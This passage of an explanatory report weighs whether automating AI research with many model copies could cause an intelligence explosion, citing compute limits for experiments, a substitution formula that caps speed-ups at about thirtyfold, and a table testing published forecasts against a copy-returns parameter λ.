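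Even a self-sustaining loop might improve only some abilities. AI can quickly test whether a program runs faster, but it takes much longer to find out whether a new network design still works at a larger scale. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training a model. If AI makes one a million times cheaper and cannot improve the other, the total cost only halves. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, because progress stalls once most of the remaining cost comes from the process AI cannot improve. They also think AI could accelerate in tasks with quick feedback, such as coding and mathematics, without doing so in messier work. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, similarly argues that automating AI research is not enough for general superintelligence.

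### Experiments need chips

Copies of a researcher also need compute for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs, and the rest went to experiments and other training. If a million copies share the compute that a thousand people used for experiments, most of the copies will have to wait to run theirs.

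How much this matters depends on whether careful thought can replace experiments. Economists often use a formula that allows partial replacement. In one version, with equal weights on experiment compute E and research labour L, both starting at 1,

Speed = (½ × E^(−0.2) + ½ × L^(−0.2))^(−5)

If E stays at 1, a thousandfold increase in L makes research about 10 times as fast, and a millionfold increase makes it about 24 times as fast. As L grows without limit, the second term approaches zero and the speed approaches a ceiling of 2^5, or 32. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* uses the same exponent and similarly calculates that unlimited numbers of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress only about 30-fold.

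A thirtyfold speed-up, if it lasted, would still fit a decade of progress into four months. The figure also depends heavily on the exponent, and economists do not know its value for AI research. In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate how easily AI companies can substitute researchers for compute, but their results were inconclusive.

Better algorithms can relieve the shortage. Forethought points out that past improvements in algorithms have reduced the computing power needed for experiments and training runs, so the same chips could run more of them. This helps less if useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models. Chan and colleagues report that, in that case, the limited data available would rule out a software-driven explosion. They hope that researchers will get better at using small models to predict how large ones will perform, which scaling laws already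 make possible to some extent.

A new algorithm may also need more compute to be useful. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that much past progress in algorithms helped mainly in large training runs. If this continues, automated researchers running on a fixed stock of chips would eventually produce ideas faster than their company could use them.

### Which timelines depend on copies?

Expert surveys rarely include a question about how many copies respondents have in mind. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. The combined forecast was a 50 per cent chance by 2047, thirteen years earlier than in the 2022 survey. Researchers could give that answer whether they expected better single models or enormous teams of copies.

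A pilot study by METR addressed the feedback loop more directly. In August 2025, METR asked forecasters how likely it was that effective compute, which combines better algorithms with more training compute, would grow three times as fast by 2029. The median expert gave a 20 per cent chance, and the median superforecaster, a generalist with a strong record of predictions, gave 8 per cent. If a company could run a thousand times as many researchers and nothing else held them back, a λ of only 0.16 would be enough for this speed-up.

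Forecasts of what a single AI system will be able to do depend less on λ. Chan and colleagues extrapolate the trend in the length of tasks AI can complete, and suggest that by mid-2028 it will be able to carry out research projects lasting months. Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60 per cent chance that a system powerful enough to build its own successor will exist by the end of 2028. Neither forecast implies that having a million copies work on the successor would make it arrive much sooner.

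The AI Futures Project, which publishes some of the earliest forecasts, relies more on the loop. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites the project's November 2026 update, whose title puts the intelligence explosion in 2027. The project's model also includes improvement in "research taste", the skill of choosing good experiments, so a low λ would weaken the forecast but not necessarily refute it.

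Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who founded a company to automate work, expect slower progress. They told Patel in *AGI is still 30 years away* that they expect human-level AI in 2045 or later. Besiroglu compares talk of an intelligence explosion to calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion", even though changes in farming, transport, law and finance also mattered. In AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan expects AI's effects to spread gradually unless something like recursive self-improvement breaks the pattern. A low λ makes such a break less likely.

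| Forecast | What it depends on | If λ for copies is low |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil: a computer passes the Turing test by 2029 | One capable system | Survives |
| Chan and colleagues: AI can do months-long research projects by mid-2028 | A trend in single systems | Mostly survives |
| Amodei: a tenfold speed-up in biology | Very able minds in large numbers | Survives if each mind is able enough |
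| Erdil and Besiroglu: human-level AI in 2045 or later | Many changes across the economy | Survives |
| Kurzweil: a singularity in about 2045 | Total computing treated as intelligence | Loses its main argument |
| Chan and colleagues: AI progress ten times as fast 17 months after full automation | Copies multiplying faster than problems get harder | Fails if λ is below δ |

The word "mostly" in the second row allows for an indirect effect. According to Naam, Anthropic says that more powerful AI has been key to maintaining the current pace of progress. If better single models increasingly depend on research done by many copies, a low λ could slow their development too.
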